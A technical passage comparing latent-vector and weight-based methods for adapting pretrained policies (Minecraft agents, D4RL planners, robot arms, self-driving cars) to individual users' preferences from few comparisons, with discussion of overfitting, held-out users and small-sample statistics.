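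J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − J(π_R) ] + [ J(π_R) − J(π̂) ]

The first bracket is the approximation error, the difference between the behaviour she wants and the closest one the search can reach. If she wants a gap of 2.6 seconds and no latent vector gives more than 2.2, the approximation error is 0.4 seconds, however many answers she gives. The second bracket is the estimation error, which arises when the search picks the wrong vector. For instance, two mistaken answers might lead it to 1.8 seconds when 2.2 was available. More answers usually reduce this error.

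Weight adaptation has a smaller approximation error, perhaps close to zero, but it has many more ways to go wrong. Some invented error curves illustrate the trade-off, with n as the number of comparisons:

latent error = 0.10 + 0.5 · √(2/n)

weight error = 0.5 · √(64/n)

The 0.10 is the approximation error of the frozen policy. The 2 and the 64 are the numbers of independent directions in which the two methods can err. The square root is typical of statistical estimates, whose error halves when the data quadruple.

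| Comparisons | Latent error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1,084 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

With 50 comparisons, the latent method performs much better. The two methods perform equally at about 1,084 comparisons. Beyond that, the latent method's fixed error of 0.10 is larger than the error added by the weights' extra freedom.

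If the policy has an error of 0.30 before any adaptation, the latent method improves on it from the 13th comparison, and the weight method only from the 178th. With fewer comparisons than a method needs, adapting the policy with that method would leave the passenger worse off.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the assumptions. An approximation error of 0.30 would lower it to about 120 comparisons, and an error of 0.02 would raise it above 27,000. If a penalty on large changes cut the 64 directions to 8, it would fall to 50 comparisons.

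The second bracket doesn't always shrink to zero, either. In the headway example, the DPO loss left the car at 2.0 seconds although the policy could produce an average of 2.6. The loss caused this error, so more answers of the same kind would not have helped.

### Six datasets with 10 to 100 comparisons

Ng and colleagues tested the two approaches with very few preference comparisons. They used recordings from D4RL, a public collection for offline learning, of three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker. They used two datasets for each body. The medium-expert dataset mixes mediocre and expert recordings, and the medium-replay dataset contains everything an agent did while learning.

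Task reward decided which of two randomly drawn segments won each comparison. Preference inversion, which fits the latent vectors of a frozen planner, competed against four alternatives:

- Full fine-tuning changed all the weights of a diffusion planner with the DPO loss and β = 5000.
- LoRA fine-tuning trained added matrices of rank 8.
- Guided sampling trained a reward model on the comparisons and used its gradient to steer a frozen planner.
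- Preference Transformer learned from the comparisons without a pretrained policy.

Pretraining took a million updates per model, and adaptation took 5,000 more. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and each is an average over five random seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

Preference inversion consistently scored higher than the alternatives, and its lead grew as the number of comparisons fell from 100 to 10. The lead was especially clear on the medium-replay datasets for the hopper and the walker. Fifty comparisons were generally enough for it to do well, although it needed 100 on the medium-expert hopper dataset.

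Full fine-tuning, LoRA and guided sampling outperformed the unadapted planner with 100 comparisons, but with fewer they often scored below it. Ng and colleagues call this negative adaptation. The invented curves show the same pattern when the unadapted policy has an error of 0.30. Preference inversion outperformed the unadapted planner even with ten comparisons.

Longer training widened the gap between the methods. Averaged over all tasks and numbers of comparisons, every method performed best at around 5,000 updates. Fine-tuning then declined steadily, and quickly after 30,000 updates, while preference inversion and guided sampling dropped a little and then stayed level. Ng and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's decline to the planner moving too far from the original.

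These averages may not show an earlier peak in performance with small datasets. Even if each update used only one comparison, 5,000 updates would go through a set of ten comparisons 500 times, but a set of 100 only 50 times. Stopping fine-tuning on ten comparisons well before 5,000 updates might therefore have avoided some of the negative adaptation.

But an engineer with only one passenger's answers would struggle to find that point. Holding out five of the twenty answers as a check leaves only fifteen for training, and accuracy on five answers can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. A method that still works well when trained too long is easier to use, even if its best result is no better.

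Guided sampling, like preference inversion, kept the planner frozen, but it trained an entire reward model on the comparisons. It stayed stable during long training, yet Ng and colleagues include it among the methods that often performed worse than the unadapted planner when comparisons were scarce. Freezing the planner may therefore protect against the effects of training for too long, but not against those of having too few comparisons.

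### Goal tuning on 17 Minecraft tasks

*Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) first described Preference Goal Tuning. This method allows a closer comparison because latent and weight adaptation both start from the same pretrained policy. Two such policies, GROOT and STEVE-1, play Minecraft. GROOT takes its instructions from a video, and STEVE-1 from a video or text. Both turn the instruction into a goal vector, which for GROOT has 512 numbers.

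Zhao and colleagues tested 17 tasks, such as hunting, collecting dirt and mining obsidian. They report the success rate for most tasks, but the average reward for three where nearly every attempt succeeds: collecting wood, exploring a mine and planting.

Zhao and colleagues put the average relative improvement at 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. A few tasks that started near zero account for much of this. GROOT's success at a task with flint rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a gain of only 6.2 percentage points but a relative improvement of 517%. Without that task, GROOT's mean improvement would be 44%. A single extreme value barely affects the median, which is less than half the mean in every case except STEVE-1 in changed environments:

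| Policy | Environments | Mean improvement reported | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | Same as in training | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| GROOT | Changed | 73.8% | 20.5% |
| STEVE-1 | Same as in training | 81.6% | 30.1% |
| STEVE-1 | Changed | 36.9% | 32.9% |

The method still helped on nearly every task. GROOT improved on all 17 tasks in the training environments, and its smallest gain was 3%. STEVE-1's success rate at hunting fell from 2.9% to 1.0%. The STEVE-1 results leave out tasks it never completed before or after tuning, because relative improvement can't be calculated from zero.

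The choice of tasks also favours latent adaptation. Zhao and colleagues dropped benchmark tasks with a success rate of zero, where the reachable set is most likely to lack the right behaviour. Their tests therefore can't show how often approximation error rules out a frozen policy.

However, a policy that fails at first may still be capable of the behaviour. When given ordinary gameplay videos as instructions, the agent never completed a task with a trident, so there were no good attempts to learn from. Zhao and colleagues recorded 20 human demonstrations and fitted the goal vector to them by imitation, leaving the weights unchanged. The agent then completed the task occasionally, though its success rate remained low.

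They also tuned OpenVLA, a robot policy that follows written instructions, on LIBERO-goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On one task OpenVLA failed so often that they raised β from 0.3 to 0.5 to make training more stable. The passenger's engineers could adjust β for each user in this way only if they could recognise an unstable fit from twenty answers.

### Familiar and changed environments

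To compare goal tuning with full fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues trained GROOT both ways on six of the tasks. Each task had three training scenarios. They tested each version in those three scenarios and in three new ones with a different starting place, landscape, tool or object position. In the hunting task, for instance, a diamond axe might replace the iron sword.

| Task | Familiar: unadapted | Goal vector | All weights | Changed: unadapted | Goal vector | All weights |
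|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood (reward) | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.46 | 3.88 | 4.22 | 4.04 |
| Stonecutter | 31.0 | 44.6 | 62.2 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Mine (reward) | 4.91 | 6.58 | 6.00 | 3.90 | 5.38 | 4.77 |
| Hunting | 31.2 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 20.8 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Pumpkin | 48.3 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 16.6 | 25.8 | 22.2 |
| Obsidian | 42.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.0 |

In the familiar scenarios, full fine-tuning did better on three tasks and goal tuning on two. At mining obsidian, full fine-tuning succeeded in 62.2% of attempts and goal tuning in 57.2%. The gap was much larger for crafting a stonecutter, with 62.2% for full fine-tuning and 44.6% for goal tuning. Approximation error could explain this larger gap, meaning that no goal vector makes the frozen policy craft a stonecutter as reliably as the fully fine-tuned policy does. The gap could also arise if the search stopped short of the best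 vector.

In the changed scenarios, goal tuning scored higher than full fine-tuning on all six tasks. Zhao and colleagues report a 13.4% advantage, which matches the geometric mean of the six score ratios. By the same calculation, full fine-tuning is about 5% better in the familiar scenarios.

The 13.4% depends heavily on the obsidian task and falls to 9.2% without it. The adapted policies' scores come from 500 attempts each. If full fine-tuning was also scored on 500, the obsidian result is 41 successes against 30. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in six. Stronger evidence is that the same method won all six tasks, which would happen only one time in 32 if either method were equally likely to win each task.

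This looks like overfitting by the fully fine-tuned policy. Zhao and colleagues argue that with so little data, a policy with all its weights free tends to memorise details of the training scenarios. The stonecutter crafting results fit this explanation, since full fine-tuning gained 31.2 percentage points in the familiar scenarios and only 1.2 in the changed ones. But goal tuning also lost most of its gain on this task, which fell from 13.6 points to 3.4.

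Overfitting also did less damage than in the D4RL experiments. Full fine-tuning improved on the unadapted policy in all six changed scenarios, so there was no negative adaptation on average. The amount of data may be the reason, since each Minecraft task used 180 good and 180 bad attempts.

The storage advantage of a vector is easier to establish. At four bytes per number, a goal vector takes about 2 kB and a full copy of the 86 million weights about 344 MB. To avoid storing a copy for every task, engineers could train one set of weights on the tasks in turn, but later training might damage earlier skills. When Zhao and colleagues did this, success at obsidian in changed scenarios went from 6.0% after the first task to 4.6%, 7.0% and 6.8% after the next three, with no clear decline. With separate vectors, one task cannot affect another, although the risk was small in this test.

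### Does fitting fewer numbers prevent overfitting?

The results in both papers suggest that latent adaptation overfits less because it fits fewer numbers. If so, methods that train an intermediate number of weights should give intermediate results. Zhao and colleagues tested three such methods on the same six tasks, with the same kind of good and bad attempts: LoRA; BitFit, which trains only the constants added in each layer; and VeRA, which uses fixed random matrices and trains only vectors that rescale them.

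The next table gives each method's geometric mean improvement over the unadapted policy in the changed scenarios, calculated from the reported scores. The last row is for a policy whose weights were trained on all six tasks together.

| What training changes | Numbers trained | Improvement, six tasks | Without obsidian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 86 million | 17% | 13% |
| LoRA | 393,000 | 30% | 14% |
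| BitFit | 80,000 | 15% | 9% |
| VeRA | 15,000 | 5% | 16% |
| Goal vector | 512 | 33% | 23% |
| All weights, six tasks together | 86 million | 36% | 21% |

The improvements don't follow the number of trained values. LoRA came close to the goal vector while training nearly 770 times as many values, and VeRA trained far fewer than LoRA but did worst. Most of the difference between LoRA and VeRA comes from obsidian, where LoRA reached 10.6% and VeRA 2.6%. Without obsidian, the ranking is closer to what the parameter-count explanation predicts, but BitFit still doesn't fit. LoRA, VeRA and BitFit all beat the goal vector at hunting and fell slightly below the unadapted policy at crafting a stonecutter.

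Training on six tasks together fits the explanation least well. It changes all 86 million weights, yet it did about as well as the goal vector in the changed scenarios, with better results on three tasks and worse results on three. It used more data, and more varied data, so it isn't a few-shot method. But its results suggest that a narrow training set causes much of the overfitting. For the passenger, engineers could widen the training set by mixing in comparisons from other users or recordings from pretraining, much as Marta and colleagues reduced reward forgetting by reusing old comparisons.

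The D4RL results support the same conclusion. Ng and colleagues found that LoRA closely matched full fine-tuning, with slight gains at 10 and 25 comparisons and mixed results at 50 and 100. In a layer with 256 inputs and outputs, rank-8 LoRA trains one-sixteenth as many parameters as full fine-tuning. If the number of trained parameters were the main cause, a reduction of that size should have helped clearly. Increasing the latent vector's length from 2 to 32 also had little effect.

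Statistical theory gives no reason to expect a simple relation either, because a rule with a single adjustable number can be extremely flexible. For example, a program might predict that the passenger prefers clip A whenever sin(θx) is positive, where x is some measurement of the pair. For suitable values of x, any pattern of twenty answers, even a random one, has some θ that fits it.

A model with many weights can also behave like a small one. In a linear model with a quadratic penalty on changes, the effective number of parameters is

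d_eff = Σ_j λ_j / (λ_j + α)

Here λ_j measures how strongly the answers determine direction j, and α is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has 64 directions, two with λ = 10 and 62 with λ = 0.1. With α = 1, the effective number is about 7.5, close to the 8 directions that brought the crossing of the invented curves down to 50 comparisons. The penalty also holds back changes that the passenger wants.

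A more likely explanation is that pretraining gives the latent vector useful directions. The planner of Ng and colleagues has learned the effects of changing z, and many of those changes turn one recorded way of moving into another. LoRA's matrices don't get this pretraining, so a small step in a random direction of weight space may alter the steering, the braking and the response to traffic lights all at once. If this explanation is right, adapting sixteen arbitrary combinations of weights would work less well than adapting the sixteen numbers in z, but neither paper tests this.

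### Other differences between the methods

In the D4RL experiments, the methods differ in pretraining as well as in what they adjust. The fine-tuning baselines start from a plain diffusion planner. Preference inversion starts from a planner that learned to use a summary of each trajectory, and this pretraining might help even without a user's answers. Ng and colleagues compare their adapted planner with the plain one. A fairer comparison would have been with their own planner given an uninformative latent vector, such as one with every entry set to 0.5.

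The losses also differ, since preference inversion imitates the winners and full fine-tuning uses DPO. Zhao and colleagues tried both losses with both approaches on four Minecraft tasks, and the loss had the larger effect on all four. At mining obsidian, switching from imitation to DPO raised the success rate by 39 percentage points for the goal vector and 47 for all the weights, whereas switching between the vector and the weights changed it by only 3 to 5. Because DPO was the better loss in Minecraft, these results don't show that it handicapped the baselines of Ng and colleagues. But the results of Ng and colleagues can't be attributed to the latent vector, because the loss changed with it.

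Settings such as β and the learning rate can also favour one method. Ng and colleagues used β = 5000 for full fine-tuning. A different β could have kept the planner closer to the original with only ten comparisons. Zhao and colleagues tuned β on the wood task, but the best value for adapting 512 numbers may not be the best for adapting 86 million.

The two papers also measure sample efficiency in different circumstances. Preference inversion learns from clips that already exist. Goal Tuning collects new attempts with the current goal vector, which probably makes each example more useful but requires 360 attempts per task in every round. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these attempts on a real robot could be expensive or dangerous. Their results don't show whether twenty comparisons of stored clips would be enough for a manufacturer.

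A more basic limitation is that the labels come mainly from task reward or success, which makes approximation error look small. The medium-expert datasets contain expert recordings, so they already include the behaviour that the simulated user wants. The latent space of Ng and colleagues also arranges trajectories roughly by score, so the search only has to find the high-scoring region. A preference for hopping gently might be poorly represented in the latent space, in which case changing the weights could become worthwhile after far fewer comparisons.

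Reward labels also make it unclear what counts as overfitting. For the passenger, overfitting would mean learning incidental features of her twenty clips, such as a preference for the road that happened to appear in most of the clips she chose. A test on task reward can't detect this kind of overfitting.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches using human rankings only once, on the hill-climbing task. In familiar terrain, the skill rating was 26.0 for goal tuning and 25.4 for full fine-tuning, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9. In changed terrain, the ratings were 26.0 and 25.0, with an uncertainty of about 1.2. The order agrees with their other results, but the differences are too small to show that either approach is better.

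### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A controlled experiment would adapt the same pretrained planner, which accepts a latent vector z, in every condition. In the conditions that adapt the weights, z would stay fixed at the average of the recorded trajectories' vectors. All the methods would use the same clips and answers. They would also use the same two losses, since the noise-error version of DPO can adjust z as easily as weights.

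The most useful addition would be a method that fits sixteen numbers with no special meaning. If θ₀ is the planner's original weights, and P is a fixed random matrix with sixteen columns, the program would fit only the vector u in

θ = θ₀ + P · u

This has as many adjustable numbers as z, but each one changes a random combination of weights. Comparisons between the conditions would then separate the explanations:

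| Conditions to compare | What differs | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, starting from a plain or a conditioned planner | Pretraining | Conditioned pretraining helps by itself |
| z fitted by imitation or by DPO | Loss | The loss explains part of the published gap |
| z or sixteen random directions | What the numbers control | Pretraining gave z useful directions |
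| Sixteen random directions or all weights | How many numbers change | The number of parameters matters |
| z with 20 answers or with 20,000 | Amount of data | The size of the estimation error |

If z and the random directions overfitted equally little, the number of parameters would be a good explanation. If z did much better, engineers should focus on how they build the latent space, and making an adapter smaller would help little.

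The simulated users should prefer different movements among equally competent ones. Some should prefer behaviour that is rare or absent in the recordings, because otherwise approximation error would hardly appear. For each user, the program would fit a policy to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 answers. It would repeat each fit with several random draws of clips, since an unlucky set of twenty can produce a poor fit with any method.

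To compare the methods fairly, engineers would choose each method's learning rate, number of updates and the strength of any penalty on a separate group of users, choosing them anew for each number of answers. They would fix these settings before the test, which would then show whether sensible early stopping removes the negative adaptation that Ng and colleagues saw.

The program could measure overfitting separately by comparing how well each fitted policy's implied preferences match the answers used for fitting and 200 new answers from the same user. A model that fits all twenty original answers but predicts only 60% of the new ones has overfitted, while one that scores 75% on the original answers and 72% on the new ones has not, even if a more flexible method could do better. The program should also test the planner's driving on new roads, because a model may predict preferences well and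 still drive badly.

Further runs could let each method collect new clips with its current policy, while keeping the total number of answers the same. If much of Goal Tuning's efficiency comes from new clips, weight adaptation should benefit from them too.

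## Testing on people who were not in the training data

An experiment like that could show which method best fits a given group of users, but a manufacturer also needs to know whether the method will suit people who buy the car later. Good results on users whose data trained the model are weak evidence of how well it will suit other people.

### What a test can hold out

A held-out test measures a model on something that its training did not include. In preference adaptation, researchers can hold out four different things:

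- Comparisons: the model predicts new answers from people whose earlier answers trained it.
- Scenes: the people and the task stay the same, but the car drives in a new town.
- Tasks: the car has to do something new, such as merging onto a motorway after training only on town driving.
- Users: the model adapts to somebody who supplied no data for pretraining or tuning.

A method can do well on new comparisons, scenes and tasks and still fail with new users. Suppose a manufacturer trains an encoder on 40 people's answers to comparisons between two drives. Half the people want long gaps and gentle lane changes, and the other half want short gaps and brisk lane changes. The encoder learns to place people on a single scale from calm to brisk, which describes all 40 perfectly. The two drives differ mainly in the gap in half of the comparisons and mainly in the lane changes in the rest. Everyone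 answers against their own taste 10% of the time.

| Test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| New comparisons from the 40 people | 90% |
| The same people in a new town | 90% |
| The same people merging onto a motorway | 90% |
| A new user who wants long gaps and brisk lane changes | 50% |

If the encoder places the new user at the calm end, the model correctly predicts 90% of her answers about gaps but only 10% of her answers about lane changes. At the brisk end, it predicts 10% of her answers about gaps and 90% about lane changes. Either way, its overall accuracy is no better than chance, and more answers from her won't help, because no point on the scale describes her. Testing on a new user who resembled the original 40 people would not have revealed this problem, so the test group has to vary as widely as the future customers do.

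Few published tests use people who were left out of the training data. Zhao and colleagues held out scenes instead, by testing in changed Minecraft environments. Barreto and colleagues noted that earlier tests of variational preference learning used only users represented in the training data. Kim and colleagues, in their 30-user experiment, also tested their models on the same users whose labels had trained them.

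### A protocol for new users

A sound test would go as follows:

1. Before pretraining, engineers divide the people into a training group, a tuning group and a test group. All of a person's data goes into one group, including recordings of their own driving.
2. They fix the number of comparisons per test user, for example at twenty. Answers used to decide when to stop training count towards the twenty.
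3. They choose the learning rate, the penalties and everything else on the tuning group, and then change nothing.
4. They fit the policy to each test user once and report the results for each person separately.

The split between training and test drivers has to come before pretraining because the recordings shape the latent space. If the passenger's own trips are among them, the space already contains a vector for her way of driving, and finding it with twenty answers is easier than finding one for someone whose trips were left out. Test data can also leak in smaller ways, such as when engineers pick the style measures that vary most across all the drivers, including the test group.

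With only 30 people, a test group of five is very small. Engineers can instead repeat the whole procedure six times, holding out a different five people each time, so that everyone is a test user once. This requires pretraining six models, which may take too much compute.

Engineers should take three measurements for each test user. The first is how well the fitted model predicts the user's answers to new comparisons. This measurement is not enough by itself, because a model can predict a user's preferences well and still be unable to produce the behaviour the user prefers.

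Researchers should also ask each passenger to compare the policy adapted to her with the unadapted policy and with one adapted to somebody else, without telling her which is which. The last comparison matters because adaptation might improve the car's driving for everyone. If she likes somebody else's policy as much as her own, the method hasn't personalised the driving to her.

Finally, they should measure whether the car still drives competently, for instance by counting collisions and completed routes. They should report this separately because of the earlier cases of reward forgetting.

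Averages can hide users for whom the method fails. If it predicts 80% of the answers for 27 people and 50% for the other three, the average is still 77%. But the lowest individual result is also misleading when each person answers only a few test questions. Suppose the true accuracy is 75% for each of 30 users, and each answers 50 test comparisons. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 62% on average. With 200 comparisons each, it will be about 69%. Kim and colleagues reported the average among the least satisfied 30% of users, which is less sensitive to chance.

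### The three-person walking study

The three people who compared walks for Ng and colleagues were new to the model, because an algorithm had generated all 750 walks used for pretraining. After fitting latent vectors to each person's 100 comparisons, the researchers used preference inversion and its two strongest competitors to generate 100 walks each. Asked which walks best matched what they had been looking for, the three people chose those from preference inversion by a wide margin.

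One of the three people wanted the robot to hop gently, another wanted it to lean forward and swing its back leg high, and the third wanted it to keep its body upright and its front knee bent. A single attractive walk could hardly have satisfied all of them, so the method probably picked up individual preferences.

The test was easier than the passenger's case. Ng and colleagues told the participants to choose consistently and to write down their criteria, which probably made their answers more regular than ordinary taste. The pairs came from the same kind of generated walks as the pretraining data, so the reachable set probably contained what each person wanted. Each person also gave 100 answers, five times as many as the passenger will. The results with ten comparisons came from simulated users.

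Three people are also too few to rule out that the method fails for most users, even if it succeeds for all three. Here, success means that a person gave the method most of their votes. If p is the share of all users for whom it would succeed, the chance of three successes with randomly chosen users is p³, which is 5% when p is about 0.37. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is therefore about 37%.

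Collecting more votes from the same people hardly helps, because one person's votes tend to agree with each other. Statisticians describe this with the within-person correlation ρ, the share of the variation in the votes that comes from differences between people. If m people each make n judgments, together these are worth

n_eff = m · n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent judgments. Suppose the three people cast 100 votes each and ρ is 0.2. The 300 votes are then worth 300/20.8, or about 14. Even a million votes each would be worth no more than 3/0.2 = 15. If preference inversion had won 80% of the votes, treating all 300 as independent would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 14 independent votes it is about 21 points, and even that is optimistic because the usual formula works badly with only three people.

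Spreading the same 300 votes over more people would be much more informative:

| People | Votes from each | Worth in independent votes, ρ = 0.2 | Lower bound if the method succeeds for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 14 | 37% of users |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 74% |
| 30 | 10 | 107 | 90% |
| 100 | 3 | 214 | 97% |

The figures in the last column are valid only if a few votes are enough to tell whether the method succeeded for a person, which is doubtful with only three. Thirty people with ten votes each might be a sensible compromise. All the figures in the table are valid only if the participants are a random sample of users, and volunteers from a university laboratory usually aren't.

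Ng and colleagues treat the study as an initial indication and plan to survey more people. The study shows that preference inversion can work with real answers, but it can't show how often it does.

### Doing the task and following the preference

A policy can complete every task without following the user's preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures task completion and preference-following separately. It has 312 simulated tasks for a robot arm and 37 preferences, which the robot receives as written instructions. Motion preferences concern the robot's path, such as keeping away from the stove. Skill preferences concern how it performs an action, such as picking up a mug by its handle. User-profile preferences, such as a preference for dairy products, affect which object it chooses.

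A program gives each attempt a label d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it satisfies the preference. The preference score over N attempts is

score = (1/N) · Σ_i success_i · d_i

where success_i is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't. A failed attempt therefore scores zero however closely the robot followed the preference.

Li and colleagues tested six policies without any training on preferences. The strongest was π0.5, the instruction-following model that Rho and colleagues also used:

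| Preference | Tasks completed | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | not applicable |
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% |

Measured by task success alone, π0.5 was nearly perfect for motion and skill preferences, but the average label among its successful attempts was almost exactly 1/4 in both categories. This could mean that every attempt satisfied the preference slightly, or that a quarter satisfied it fully and the rest not at all. A user would notice the difference, so a report should also include how often each label occurred.

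In familiar layouts, training on demonstrations of the preferences raised the overall score to 82.5%, and the policy completed 85.0% of the tasks. It scored only 28.4% and completed 37.5% of the tasks when the same tasks and preferences appeared in new layouts.

The benchmark also shows why retained skill should be measured separately. When π0.5 was trained on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, its success rate on tasks without a preference was only 52.3%. Training on both together kept that rate at 91.0%, but the success rate with motion preferences was 66.9%, compared with 90.0% after training on preferences alone.

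Li and colleagues hold out layouts and tasks but not people. Their closest test to a new user is one with new combinations of preferences. After learning two preferences separately, the policy scored 25.0% when it had to satisfy both at once. In a harder version, it learned preference A alone and A together with B, then had to follow B alone. It completed 37.5% of these tasks but scored zero on preference B. This matters because a passenger who wants long gaps and brisk lane changes may combine two familiar preferences in a way that no earlier user did.

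The instructions in this benchmark state what the person wants, so the robot never has to infer it. Fifteen people rated the plausibility of the preferences at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but none of them supplied comparisons for a policy to learn from. A method that infers preferences from twenty answers could make additional mistakes that this benchmark would not detect.

### Fifty drivers with a model each

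*Driving Like Yourself* measures how closely a car's driving resembles a particular person's. The researchers recorded 50 people in a simulator, each driving the same four one-kilometre routes several times. They described each drive by ten measures of style, chosen because they varied most between drivers. To compare two sets of drives X and Y, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

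Here k is a function that is large when two drives have similar measures. The first two terms measure how similar the drives are within each set, and the last term measures how similar they are between the sets. MMD is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. The similarity score is 1/(1 + MMD), so a score of 1 means the distributions match perfectly.

Two sets of drives by the same person had an average similarity of 0.941, compared with 0.681 for drives by different people, so the similarity measure can distinguish between drivers. Fine-tuning the last part of a driving policy on each person's own recordings, a form of weight adaptation, raised average similarity to the target driver from 0.665 to 0.680.

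This small improvement closes about 5% of the gap between the unadapted car and the person's own consistency, and it leaves the car about as similar to its target driver as a random other driver is. Similarity increased for 84% of the 50 drivers on one route and 76% on the other. The fine-tuning also targeted the same ten measures that the score uses, so the score can't show whether the car captured anything else about a person's driving.

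The original policy learned from computer-generated driving, so all 50 drivers were new to it. But each personalised model trained on its own driver's recordings, and all 50 drivers influenced the choice of style measures. The study did not test the finished method on a separate group of drivers. It shows that fine-tuning can move a policy slightly towards a person who provides about an hour of driving, but it doesn't test adaptation from a few comparisons.

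In the study's preference test, 76% of the 50 participants preferred the adapted car on one route and 72% on the other. With one vote per person on each route, the lower bound on the share of people who would prefer it is about 60%, much higher than three participants could give. However, adaptation also raised the car's driving score from 58.2 to 70.1 out of 100, while the share of completed routes hardly changed, at 98.4% compared with 98.9%. Participants may have preferred the adapted car because it drove better. Comparing it with a car adapted to a different driver would have shown whether they cared about the personal style.

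### Five unseen drivers

*Drive My Way* recorded 30 people driving in 20 simulated traffic scenarios, aligned its policy with 25 of them, and kept the other five for testing. A new driver fills in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. A text encoder turns the answers into a latent vector, and the policy drives according to that vector. This is a form of latent adaptation, but it doesn't use preference comparisons.

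To make questionnaires useful, the researchers trained the text encoder together with an encoder of driving behaviour. If p_m is the vector for driver m's questionnaire and b_m the vector for a short stretch of the same person's driving, the loss is

L = −log( exp(sim(p_m, b_m)/T) / Σ_j exp(sim(p_j, b_m)/T) )

where sim is the cosine similarity, T is a constant, and the sum runs over all drivers j. The loss falls when a person's questionnaire vector is closer to their own driving than other people's questionnaire vectors are. The encoder can then guess how a stranger drives from how similar people drive.

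The test grouped all 30 drivers into clusters by their recorded driving. It then counted the routes, out of 12, on which the car's driving fell into the right person's cluster. Ten evaluators also rated how similar the car's driving was to that person's.

| Driver | Used for alignment? | Routes in the right cluster | Average similarity rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | 11 of 12 | 8.7 |
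| D2 | Yes | 11 of 12 | 8.3 |
| D3 | No | 10 of 12 | 7.8 |
| D4 | No | 10 of 12 | 8.0 |

The method did almost as well for the two unseen drivers as for the others, getting one fewer route right for each. An alternative method, which described each driver by a preferred balance of speed and comfort, got only three routes right for one unseen driver and four for the other. These results suggest that a questionnaire can reveal something about a new person's style.

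The evidence covers very few people, though. Even if the method had succeeded for all five unseen drivers, the lower confidence bound on the share of users it works for would be 55%. Matching a cluster is also a coarse test. If the 30 drivers fell into three equal clusters, a car could get a perfect score for D3 by driving like any of the ten people in D3's cluster. In a larger set of ten drivers, the number of correct routes ranged from 8 to 12, so the method worked noticeably worse for some people than for others.

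The two unseen drivers, D3 and D4, may not have been fully held out either. The researchers compared two ways of summarising the questionnaire and reported the results for the same four drivers. With the simpler summary, the car got only three routes right for D3 and six for D4. If these results influenced the choice of summary, D3 and D4 helped to tune the method.

### Whether a car should drive like its passenger

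Both driving studies treat a person's own driving as the target. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with 15 students. The participants first drove a 9.6-mile simulated track. In a later session they rode as passengers in four cars, one driving in their own style, one in another participant's, one aggressively and one defensively. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

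On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one of four driving tasks. In each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the car they thought drove most like them, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real style.

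The statistics call for some caution because Basu and colleagues treated the four tasks as separate data points, which gave about 60 from 15 people. With a within-person correlation of 0.2, these would be equivalent to only about 38 independent points, and the test statistic would fall from 2.58 to about 2.0, which is borderline significant. Participants could also choose among only four styles, so the study found the best of these rather than anyone's ideal.

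Schrum and colleagues also found that many people preferred a style other than their own, but some wanted a more cautious style and others a more aggressive one. The direction may depend on the people and the traffic, but both studies suggest that many people don't want a car that drives as they do. If the passenger keeps a gap of 1.8 seconds when she drives and wants 2.6 seconds when she rides, a car that keeps 1.8 would get a perfect similarity score. Her comparisons are better evidence of what she wants, and a good test should ask her to judge the adapted car as a passenger.

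People in the study liked the driving style they believed to be their own. If researchers tell test participants that a car has learned from them, the participants may approve of it for that reason, even if the adaptation did nothing.

### Inconsistent answers

Nobody can predict a person's answers better than the person repeats them. Suppose the passenger gives her more likely answer to a pair with probability q each time she sees it. If she sees the pair twice and doesn't remember her first answer, the two answers agree with probability

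r = q² + (1 − q)²

A test can measure r by repeating some pairs, and then solve for q:

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If a person gives the same answer to a repeated pair 82% of the time, no model can be expected to predict more than 90% of her answers. If she gives the same answer only 61% of the time, the limit is about 73%, so a model that predicts 72% of her answers is close to the best possible. For someone with a limit of 95%, 72% would be a poor result. When some pairs are harder than others, the true limit is a little lower than this calculation gives. Researchers should swap the left and right clips and leave some time between repeats, because people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

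A person's answers can also form a circle. The passenger might prefer drive A to B, B to C, and C to A, although no set of utilities can rank the drives this way. Someone who answers at random produces a circle a quarter of the time with three drives, so one circle doesn't prove that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for her. The same circle appearing each time she repeated the comparisons would suggest that she judges different pairs by different standards, perhaps by comfort when the speeds are similar and by speed when they are not.

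### Tastes that depend on the situation or change over time

In the study by Basu and colleagues, the difference between preferred and actual style depended on the driving task. In one task, a slow car forced participants to change lanes, and they then moved back to the right lane. On average, they preferred a more aggressive style than their own in this task. Some had left larger gaps than the defensive car. One participant, unknowingly riding with their own style, said the car left more room than they would have.

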